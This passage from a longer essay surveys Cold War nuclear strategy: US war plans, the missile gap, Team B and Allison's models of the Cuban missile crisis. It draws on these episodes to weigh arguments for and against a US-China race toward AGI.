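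The plan grew out of a quarrel between the services. The Navy was about to put Polaris missiles on submarines, and the Air Force wanted its Strategic Air Command (SAC) to control them. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer at the time, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he urged his superiors to drop this demand and press instead for a single war plan, with the planners based next to SAC in Omaha. The Air Force argued that the planning required SAC's computers, but a Navy investigation found that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work.

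The sharpest criticism of SIOP-62 also came from inside the government. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, and General George Decker, the head of the Army, thought its damage goals were excessive. President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, went to Omaha and came back with similar doubts. Eisenhower said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he was about to leave office, and he let it go ahead. The Navy's case for a smaller attack was sensible, though it also suited Polaris, which could hit cities but was not accurate enough to destroy well-protected military targets.

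### McNamara's two doctrines

Robert McNamara was briefed on SIOP-62 two weeks after he became defense secretary, and worried that the war plan would cause "fantastic" fallout. He had brought in several RAND analysts as Pentagon staff or consultants. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, drafted a memorandum that went to top commanders in May 1961 as part of McNamara's early effort to change the plan.

RAND analysts such as William Kaufmann wanted the United States to open a nuclear war by attacking Soviet forces away from cities, while holding back a secure reserve. As long as Soviet cities survived, Washington could threaten them with the reserve, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. McNamara defended this idea in a speech at the University of Michigan in 1962.

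SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962. It replaced the single massive attack with five options, as Burr (2007) explains in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. A president could now strike nuclear forces alone or add other military targets or cities, and could leave out whole countries. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, planners aimed only 18 percent of the weapons at cities and industry.

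The theorists did change the war plan, but official estimates suggest that sparing the cities would have reduced Soviet deaths by only about a fifth. *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (National Security Archive, 2018) cites estimates from the early 1960s that a strike on military targets alone, with weapons bursting at ground level, would kill 55 million Soviet citizens, while a strike that included cities would kill 70 million. SIOP-63 also kept the 90 percent goal for nuclear targets, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. One insider later described the options as "five choices for massive retaliation".

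The planners in Omaha had two good objections to McNamara's theory. Nobody could know whether the Soviets would accept his reasoning and spare American cities in return. A controlled war also required the president to keep giving orders, but a Soviet attack would probably have cut the communications he needed.

McNamara himself soon lost faith in the idea. *Assured Destruction*, a chapter in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, describes an abrupt turn in 1963 from avoiding cities to threatening them. Under the new doctrine, the United States needed enough forces to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. One version of the standard required being able to destroy 30 percent of the population, 50 percent of industry and 150 cities.

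Assured destruction was very useful for holding down budgets. If the Air Force wants two weapons for every Soviet missile site, it needs 400 for 200 sites and 2,000 if the Soviets build 1,000. But the number of large Soviet cities hardly changes, so a force meant to destroy cities has to grow only if fewer of its weapons would survive an attack or get through the defenses. The services had been using the earlier doctrine to ask for more money, while President Lyndon Johnson wanted to pay for his domestic program. *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966* presents McNamara's strategy as an attempt to reconcile that program with the country's attachment to nuclear superiority.

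The war plan did not follow the new doctrine. A Joint Staff review in June 1964 reaffirmed the same five options and kept Soviet nuclear forces as the top priority, now with a 95 percent damage goal for the most important of them. Attacks on cities were a "secondary concern". McNamara's way of thinking appears mainly in the review's calculations of how many cities and factories the United States would have to destroy before China or the Soviet Union was no longer "viable".

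McNamara said in his public speech on "Mutual Deterrence" that assured destruction was "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept". His own officers found his thinking harder to determine. In April 1966 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked his staff to combine McNamara's scattered statements into a single paper, which became the subject of *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966). Assured destruction also had limits as a budget yardstick. For the 1968 budget, McNamara's draft memorandum to Johnson recommended keeping the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but increasing the number of warheads by fitting 400 of the missiles with several each, all with separate targets.

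### Smaller options on paper

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, received their first SIOP briefing in January 1969. They found the options too destructive to make a believable threat. By 1971 the plan looked like this, according to Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*:

| Type of strike | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
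|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemptive | All military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | Military forces and cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All military forces outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | Military forces and cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Kissinger called this the "horror strategy". He had made his name in the 1950s with a book on limited nuclear war, but he had trouble finding out what was in the plan. When he visited SAC in 1970, the briefers deliberately held some of it back. Meanwhile, RAND and the Air Force were studying small nuclear strikes, and their work may have influenced a Pentagon panel that proposed limited options in 1972.

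Nixon ordered such options in January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). His defense secretary, the former RAND analyst James Schlesinger, issued detailed guidance in April. The guidance still called for large attacks that would damage about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese economic base for war, and it described the small options only in general terms. The new plan, SIOP-5, took effect in 1976. A year later Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, complained that most of the available options were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage".

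The military's reluctance was not the only obstacle. A Pentagon study had found that the American command centers could not both survive an attack and run a limited nuclear war. General John Meyer, SAC's commander, doubted that the Soviets would see an attack as limited if it involved more than a few missiles. The CIA thought Soviet leaders might accept limits in a European war but were less likely to if the two countries were striking each other's homelands. Nitze had raised much the same objection to Schelling's advice on Berlin more than a decade earlier, and nobody had found a good answer to it.

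Carter tried again in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which was meant to let planners find new targets during a war, strike them and check the damage before striking again. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) calls the directive a bureaucratic compromise because it kept the large prepared attacks that SAC considered essential. PD-59 also put more emphasis on targeting Soviet command posts, which led Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists to ask who would be left to end the war.

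William Odom, the officer who drafted much of PD-59, later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence" was done to carry out the doctrine under President Ronald Reagan. The archive's editors think that PD-59 and NSDM-242 still set the pattern for later targeting guidance. Both may be right, since a government can adopt a theorist's language and planning process long before it can fight the kind of war the theorist had in mind.

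### Bases, locks and a treaty

The strategists have a stronger claim to have influenced where American bombers were based. The Air Staff asked RAND to study the question in 1951, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952. RAND presented the results widely within the Air Force before publishing the full study in 1954. Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four main arrangements. Bombers could operate in wartime from bases close to the Soviet Union or from overseas bases farther back. They could also fly from the United States and refuel on the way, either in the air or at overseas bases.

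Bases near the Soviet Union looked cheap because the bombers had less distance to fly, but they were also the easiest to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the same budget buys either 1,000 bombers on forward bases or 700 in the United States with the means to refuel them. If a surprise attack destroyed 80 percent of the first force and 20 percent of the second, 200 bombers would survive overseas and 560 at home. This example shows why the study counted the cost of bombers that could still reach their targets after an attack, instead of bombers on the runway.

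The study favored keeping the bombers at home and refueling them on the ground overseas. During the 1950s the Air Force came to rely on bombers based in the United States, with foreign bases in a supporting role. But SAC had its own reasons for this change. Its commanders disliked depending on exposed bases in other countries, and longer-range bombers reduced the need for them. SAC also invested heavily in tanker aircraft, although Wohlstetter's team had preferred refueling on the ground, which was cheaper. The study probably had more effect on how the Air Force thought about surprise attack than on where it based its bombers.

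In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and making more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing under the wrong conditions. A missile warhead, for example, can stay inert until a sensor detects the acceleration of a launch, which a drop during loading would not produce. The locks protect against a person who has the weapon but not the authority to use it.

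The United States later adopted both kinds of device. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott 2005) covers them along with explosives that are hard to set off by accident and weapon cores that can withstand fire. The locks became known as permissive action links. President John F. Kennedy's June 1962 order on them concerned weapons in NATO, according to President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

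The presidential order came less than four years after the proposal, which is very fast compared with the search for limited options. The timing does not prove that Iklé caused the order. Engineers had started work on locks before the government asked for them, and newer weapons were simpler to arm, so complexity no longer offered much protection. Washington also worried about American weapons at allied bases, where foreign troops were close to them. Iklé's study gave officials a clear account of the danger and a remedy, but they might well have found the same remedy without him.

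The ABM Treaty of 1972 is the best evidence that a general theory influenced policy. It fitted Schelling and Halperin's case for arms control, and many strategists thought that missile defenses would only lead to more missiles. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 warheads and the United States built a defense that could stop 500. The Soviets could restore the original threat by adding 500 warheads, and both countries would have spent heavily for nothing. In the 1960s, McNamara used this argument against deploying missile defenses. The treaty later limited each side to two defensive sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one.

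Nixon signed the treaty without believing in mutual assured destruction. *Rethinking the Bomb* quotes James Cameron, who writes that Nixon hated the theory and thought its logic "defeatist and naïve". He wanted the treaty because the Vietnam War had made military spending unpopular, the economy was weak, and available missile defenses did not work very well. The theorists gave him a good argument for it. The United States then spent heavily on more accurate missiles and on finding Soviet submarines, which made little sense if its leaders had accepted that both sides should remain vulnerable.

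### Influence or justification

Historians disagree about how much influence these cases show. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Kaplan follows RAND's analysts from their early studies into McNamara's Pentagon, where they tried to impose what he calls a rational order on nuclear weapons. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, also believed that analysis made a difference, because it gave a defense secretary grounds to refuse the military services' requests. Enthoven's firsthand account is valuable, but he was judging his own work.

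Bruce Kuklick takes the opposite view, writing that the strategists "groped in the dark" and that their ideas "had little causal impact". He argues that officials mostly used these ideas to justify decisions they had made for other reasons. David Alan Rosenberg looks for nuclear strategy in war plans, budgets and deployments instead of concepts and speeches. In his history of SIOP-62, the main forces that shaped the plan were SAC's growing independence and intelligence reports that kept adding targets to its list.

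Gavin places more weight on alliances. He thinks America's promises to protect its allies, and its wish to keep them from building their own bombs, explain much that the theory of mutual deterrence doesn't, such as the continuing search for nuclear superiority. They also explain why presidents talked about flexible options that their war plans barely contained, since the talk was partly meant for allies.

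These historians are partly explaining different things. Kaplan is strongest on who persuaded whom in Washington, and Rosenberg on what the bombers would have done. A RAND analyst could persuade McNamara and still have almost no effect on a target list in Omaha. Rosenberg's evidence is better for judging whether theory governed American nuclear forces, because in a war a president would have had to work with the target list.

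To tell whether advice influenced a decision or only justified it, one needs to know what officials would have done without it. Records from before the advice arrived are the most useful. If SAC's internal plans from 1950 already called for bringing the bombers home, RAND deserves less credit for the move. The details of a decision also help. SIOP-63 included a reserve force and the option of sparing cities, as the analysts had recommended and against the wishes of the planners in Omaha, so coincidence is a poor explanation. The evidence is stronger still when officials give something up to follow advice, or keep following it after it stops being convenient. McNamara's policy of sparing cities falls short on this last point, because he dropped it once the services had used it to support larger budgets.

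The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison because it had few civilian strategists of its own, although its leaders could read the American ones. Post-Cold War studies suggest that Soviet leaders had concluded that neither side could win a nuclear war. If leaders in both countries reached this conclusion from the size of the explosions, the strategists explained the nuclear stalemate but did little to create it.

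### The advice that governments took

Governments were readier to adopt specific remedies than general theories. The basing study and Iklé's proposals each dealt with a problem that officials could recognize and act on. The Air Force could move its bombers, and Kennedy could order locks, without Soviet cooperation. A limited nuclear war would have required new plans, communications that could survive an attack, and an enemy who understood the limits and agreed to observe them.

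General theories influenced policy more when someone turned them into a number or a rule. Assured destruction became a set of percentages that McNamara could use to argue against budget requests, and the case against missile defense became a limit on the number of sites. In both cases the government adopted the part it could write down and left out much of the theory.

But a specific proposal backed by figures could still fail. York's figures, as concrete as anything in the basing study, showed that a 70 percent damage goal would halve the forces that SIOP-62 required. Several senior officers agreed that the goals were too high, but the planners kept 90 percent and later raised it to 95 for the most important targets. Admiral Roy Johnson, the planning staff's former deputy director, thought that SAC liked overkill because it justified more forces and a larger budget. York's figures implied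 that the Air Force needed fewer bombers, whereas Wohlstetter had advised it on how to protect them.

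## From the missile gap to the AGI gap

The United States decided how many bombers and missiles to buy partly by forecasting how many the Soviet Union would soon have. Several of these forecasts were badly wrong, some too high and others too low. The high ones are better known, as examples of threat inflation, which means presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater than the evidence supports. Some AI researchers fear that the United States will repeat this mistake by racing to build AGI against a China that isn't racing. Others fear that it will lose a real race by not taking it seriously.

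### The bomber gap

From 1955 to 1957, American intelligence agencies projected in their joint National Intelligence Estimates that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Garthoff had worked on such estimates at the CIA, so he was partly judging his former colleagues, but the forecasts he cites are now declassified.

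The analysts knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they assumed that the Soviets wanted what Americans wanted, a mistake called mirror-imaging. In 1954 they forecast 850 Soviet tankers by 1959 because the US Air Force refueled its bombers in flight. The Soviet air force had never practiced aerial refueling, and it acquired about 70 tankers. They also expected the Soviet force of medium bombers, which threatened Europe and Asia, to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* traces the Soviets' different priorities to geography and to the German invasion of 1941, which left Soviet leaders more worried about their neighbors than about a distant enemy.

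American U-2 spy planes began to photograph Soviet aircraft factories, and CIA analysts used the pictures to lower the forecasts. By 1958 the bomber gap was gone, but Americans were now worried about missiles.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961.

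A government panel had meanwhile finished a study that began as a question about fallout shelters. Its first chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND, and more than ninety people took part. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report, warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might leave the American bomber force "almost completely vulnerable", and called the next two years critical. The panel wanted the government to spend $19 billion more on weapons and $25 billion on civil defense over five years. The report was secret, but its main points soon reached the press. The Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it in 1976 and ranked its influence with that of Wohlstetter's article on the balance of terror.

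The panel's reasoning was much like Wohlstetter's, and it was sound if the Soviets were about to have hundreds of missiles. But nobody had found an operational launch site away from the test ranges. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so widely that the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* presented three possible Soviet programs. The Air Force expected about 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the director of the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200.

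Satellite photographs settled the dispute in 1961. In June the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. By September the agencies had cut it to between 10 and 25 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the missile threat at RAND, later wrote that the new intelligence showed four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. Garthoff also gives the true number as four. The September range given to officials was higher, but the Air Force dissented even from that and still thought the Soviets had about 50.

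The Soviets wanted a large missile force, but their first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. In about 1958 they apparently decided to build only a handful and wait for a better model. American analysts had assumed that a country with a working missile would mass-produce it.

### Why the estimates were too high

Analysts leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. Garthoff points out that this reasoning treats the threat as fixed. If the United States builds more missiles to counter a Soviet force that doesn't exist, Soviet leaders may respond by building one.

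They also treated the absence of evidence as uninformative. In April 1960 a working group of intelligence officers reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam, while the estimate at the time was that 35 missiles would be on launchers by the middle of that year. The Army complained in the August estimate that the other agencies were setting aside negative evidence as insufficient, which led to "unrealistic over-estimation". When the Soviets paused ICBM testing for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force took this as a sign that the missile was ready and being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical trouble.

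Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search should lower an estimate. Suppose analysts think a large missile program is 60 percent likely, and that a search would miss such a program 30 percent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the probability should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 31 percent. If they assume that the Soviets can hide everything, the probability stays at 60 percent however long they search, so they can never find out that they are wrong.

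Each agency's estimate also tended to serve its budget interests. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force had forecast 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, since it operated most of the weapons that would be used to counter it. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so their lower number does not prove better judgment.

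In the 1960 election, Kennedy attacked the Republicans for letting the missile gap open. It is still unclear how much he believed in the gap himself. Eisenhower could not easily answer him in public, because the best evidence was secret.

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to get the political benefits of a large force without paying for one. This worked for a while, but it also gave the United States a reason to build missiles much faster than he could. The Americans kept building even after they learned the truth, because by then their program had its own supporters.

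### When the estimates were too low

Americans had made the opposite mistake with the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably test one in mid-1953. They tested one the next month. President Harry Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb five months later, partly because of the shock.

After the missile gap, the ICBM forecasts went from too high to too low. The numbers in this table are all for launchers and come from Garthoff's account.

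| Date of forecast | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 (Air Force) | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

By 1964 even the Air Force's estimate was too low, at only 600 to 900 Soviet launchers by 1970. In his CIA chapter, Garthoff blames the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent" and would stop at a few hundred missiles. This was mirror-imaging too, but analysts were projecting American deterrence theory onto the Soviets rather than American forces. The United States also said it wanted only to deter, yet it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs, and the Soviets wanted at least as many.

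In 1974, Wohlstetter argued that the Pentagon's forecasts had been too low for most of the 1960s, so it was a myth that exaggerated American estimates had driven the arms race. He was right about the numbers, but they cover the period after the missile gap. By the time the forecasts became too low, the United States had already decided on most of its own ICBMs.

It is hard to show that the low forecasts left the United States in danger, because its own forces were large and it was adding warheads to its missiles. But the forecasts did damage trust in the forecasters. Each time the Soviets passed a number that analysts had thought they wouldn't reach, people who had expected worse became more credible.

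### Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed that a second team examine the same secret evidence as the official analysts. William Colby, the director of the CIA, rejected the idea. In 1976 President Gerald Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party, and the new director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

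The second team, called Team B, consisted of three panels. One studied Soviet air defenses, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet strategic objectives. The third panel, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, caused nearly all the controversy. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had argued against limited nuclear use during the Berlin crisis.

Pipes's panel argued that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years they might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Much of the argument was about what to count as evidence. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* distinguishes hard data from soft data, such as the writings of Soviet officers, and notes that the panel accused the official analysts of neglecting soft data. The complaint was fair, because a count of missiles doesn't show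 what their owner means to do with them, but it is also easier to interpret soft data to fit what one already believes.

Most of the panel's specific claims turned out to be wrong:

- It expected 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984. There were 235.
- It worried that the Soviets would deploy mobile SS-16 missiles in numbers and convert shorter-range SS-20s into ICBMs. They did neither.
- It predicted a mobile missile defense system, which never appeared.
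- It doubted that the civilian economy would restrain the military build-up. Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed their military spending, and would not speed it up again for nine years.

The panel also knew of no evidence that the Soviets could find submarines without listening for them, and treated this as ominous.

In its 1978 report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside reviews and thought the two technical panels had been useful. But it found that the choice of members had settled the third panel's outcome in advance. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise a camouflage for political pressure on the estimates.

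Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for inviting critics, but a team of critics should face another team that tries just as hard to prove them wrong. The Senate committee found that the agencies had instead sent relatively junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents.

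Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee was judging the two sides' methods without asking which side was right. Team B did badly by that standard, since ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was offering deep cuts in nuclear weapons and trying to end the arms race.

Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report and argues that some of the analytical faults it criticized persist. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) calls the exercise a disaster and quotes the researcher Pavel Podvig, who concluded from Soviet documents that the build-up came mainly from the inertia of the arms industry. The Strategy Bridge, however, quotes a Soviet war planner who said that the Kremlin did strive for superiority. Both may be true, because an arms industry that nobody can restrain will build many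 missiles, and generals will then plan how to use them.

Team B was right that official analysts had underestimated the Soviet buildup for ten years. But it wrongly assumed that because the Soviets had built more than expected, they would keep building without limit.

### Belfield's warning about a mistaken race

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, warned that AI experts could start a race by mistake. His examples were people who hated the weapons they worked on but thought that a totalitarian enemy would otherwise get them first.

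The physicists who pushed for the Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but German leaders decided against a full-scale effort in 1942. Later, a mistaken belief in a missile gap persuaded Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND that they were working to save the world. Belfield estimates that the first mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the second may have done the same for large ICBM forces by about five years. He fears that people who worry about AI safety could similarly become convinced of an "AGI gap" with China and support a crash program, which would leave less time to make AI safe.

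He draws three lessons. Experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they join a sprint. They should be suspicious of demands for secrecy, since secrecy protected both mistakes from criticism. They should also remember that governments need their help, and they should not give it too easily.

Belfield's dates are guesses, and he chose cases in which the fear was false. Someone who began with the Soviet bomb of 1949 would draw a different lesson. Belfield also concedes that the physicists were arguably right to start work on the bomb, given what they knew. His case is stronger on when to stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb program to deter, and he was the only scientist on the project to do so.

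His demand for high confidence is also too strict as a general rule. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units of value if China sprinted to AGI and the United States did not. An American sprint would prevent that loss but add a 6 percent chance of an accident that would lose 200. The expected loss from sprinting is then 12, so sprinting makes sense once the chance that China is sprinting exceeds 12 percent. If the added risk of an accident is 30 percent, the threshold rises to 60 percent. The more dangerous one thinks a hurried AGI project would be, the more evidence one should require that China is sprinting.

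### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays. Like the proponents of MAIM, he thinks automated AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage, possibly even over a nuclear power. He expects this research to produce superintelligence within perhaps a year of AGI.

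He admits that China was behind when he wrote, but doesn't find this very reassuring. China can manufacture reasonably good chips and might build power plants and data centers faster than the United States. Above all, it could steal the methods and weights of American models, because security at American laboratories is poor. He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and wants it to keep a healthy lead. He argues that the United States would have no time for safety if it led by only a few months, but could slow down at the most dangerous moment if it led by a year or two.

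Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about what China could do, so it is hard to refute with evidence about what China is doing now. The same was true of the Gaither Report. But some of Aschenbrenner's recommendations don't depend on the race being real. Better security at AI laboratories would be useful even if China isn't racing, because it would also keep models away from criminals and terrorists. A crash program, by contrast, would do most of its harm if there were no race.

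The plan to use a lead to work on safety also only works if the leader believes the lead is large enough, and officials who use worst-case estimates of their rival will rarely believe this. In 1961 the United States had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, and it kept building more.

### How far behind is China?

China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in ICBMs in 1961. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023. The gap had varied between 4 and 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

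Estimates of the lag for open models, whose weights anyone can download, are similar. Epoch put their average lag at about three months in October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December. These estimates show how fast capabilities spread to everyone, including China. They don't directly measure the Chinese lag, because although many of the best open models are Chinese, others are American or European, and some Chinese models are closed.

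Both kinds of estimate have weaknesses. They compare released models, but companies may have better ones they haven't released. A model can do well on public tests because its developer trained it for them. A developer can also train its model on a better model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If much of China's progress comes from copying, its laboratories may be good at following but less able to take the lead, and an American sprint would speed up their progress too.

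How much a seven-month lag matters also depends on the speed of progress. If AI made research five times faster, a follower seven months behind would lack what now takes almost three years to develop. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a small lead could become a large one, but it also means that China would have more to fear.

Spending points to an American advantage. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year alone. Belfield had defined a national sprint as 0.4 percent of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year, the Manhattan Project's peak share. Microsoft therefore planned to spend nearly that much by itself, although most of its data centers serve ordinary customers. American companies were competing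 with each other regardless of whether China was also competing.

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost under $6 million, and explained that this covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the figure without that explanation, and it seemed to show that money mattered less than people had thought.

China's stated aims are mixed. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Some company leaders talk more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

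The evidence supports the claim that China is competing hard in AI, but there is little public evidence of a state crash program to build superintelligence. Such a program would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. The lack of evidence should therefore make a program seem less likely, but only somewhat, because outsiders could mistake one for an ordinary cloud service, the reverse of the error Arnold imagined. Chinese policy could also change quickly if leaders came to believe that the United States was about to get superintelligence.

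American politicians have not always waited for such evidence. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Companies also have an interest in how the race is described. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", in a document that also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said China was going to win the AI race, while his company was trying to get permission to sell more chips to China. These interests don't make the claims false, just as the Army's interest did not make its missile estimate wrong, but they are a reason to check the claims against sources with less to gain.

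### The rival and the technology

An argument for racing contains a claim about the rival and a claim about the technology, and either can be wrong without the other.

| Case | The technology | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, after 1942 | Correct | Overestimated |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Correct | Underestimated |
| Missile gap | Correct | Overestimated |
| Team B on Soviet beam weapons | Overestimated | Overestimated |

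People have also underestimated technologies. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told senators that an accurate intercontinental missile would not be possible for a very long time. The Soviets tested such a missile less than twelve years later.

These errors call for different corrections. If Americans overestimate China but are right about superintelligence, they have more time than they think to make it safe, and could use it. If they are right about China but overestimate the technology, they may spend enormous sums to beat China to a technology of ordinary value. Evidence about one claim is also of little use in judging the other. Both countries could be far from superintelligence even if a Chinese model matches the best American one, and a new American model that does much better on tests doesn't show that China is about to match it.

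For the same reason, the missile gap is a poor argument for dismissing the dangers of AI. ICBMs were still dangerous after the discovery that the Soviets had only a few, and the Cuban missile crisis came the next year, in 1962. Garthoff thinks the crisis came from Soviet weakness in long-range weapons. Khrushchev could not yet threaten the United States with many missiles from Soviet territory, so he sent shorter-range ones to Cuba.

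## Accidents, organizations and the limits of the rational actor

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered about fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom, who argued for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, and six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Most accounts explain the blockade as if the United States had chosen it the way a person would. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and RAND consultant, explained the blockade three times, using a different model of government each time.

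### Three explanations of one blockade

Model I treats the nation as a unitary rational actor, and Allison cites Schelling's theory of deterrence as a refined example. On this account, the United States considered six options. Doing nothing or turning to diplomacy would give the Soviets time to finish installing the missiles. A secret offer to Fidel Castro would be pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would set American soldiers against 20,000 Soviet ones, and an air strike would kill Russians and might provoke an attack on Berlin. A blockade would show resolve but leave the next move to Khrushchev, and any fighting would take place where the US Navy was far stronger.

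Model II treats what a government does as the output of large organizations that follow routines. It explains why Kennedy learned of the missiles when he did. A CIA agent in Cuba saw one on 12 September, but his report took nine days to reach headquarters. Two days before it arrived, the intelligence chiefs had approved an estimate that the Soviets would not send such missiles. U-2s were avoiding western Cuba because China had just shot one down and Washington feared losing another. On 4 October officials decided to send a plane there, but the flight took place ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA were arguing about whose pilot should fly it.

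Organizational routines also shaped Kennedy's options. He at first wanted an air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force already had contingency plans against Castro, and it prepared an attack of at least 500 sorties. Its commander said that a small strike could be at most 90 percent effective, because the Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile. A week later, civilian experts found that moving the missiles took six days. The small strike became an option again, but by then the blockade had begun.

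Kennedy then ordered the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison inferred from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the line had probably not moved, though he admits this is partly speculation. When McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo, Anderson waved the Navy's manual at him, and he ended the meeting by suggesting that McNamara go back to his office.

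Model III explains the blockade as the result of bargaining among officials who wanted different things. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviets against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and an election was coming, so he could not ignore the missiles. McNamara at first saw little military difference between a missile in Cuba and one in Russia. The Joint Chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, did not want his brother to launch a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. When McNamara took up the blockade as a compromise, Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined him. The president trusted these three more than the advocates of an air strike, and Allison thinks this trust mattered more than the arguments.

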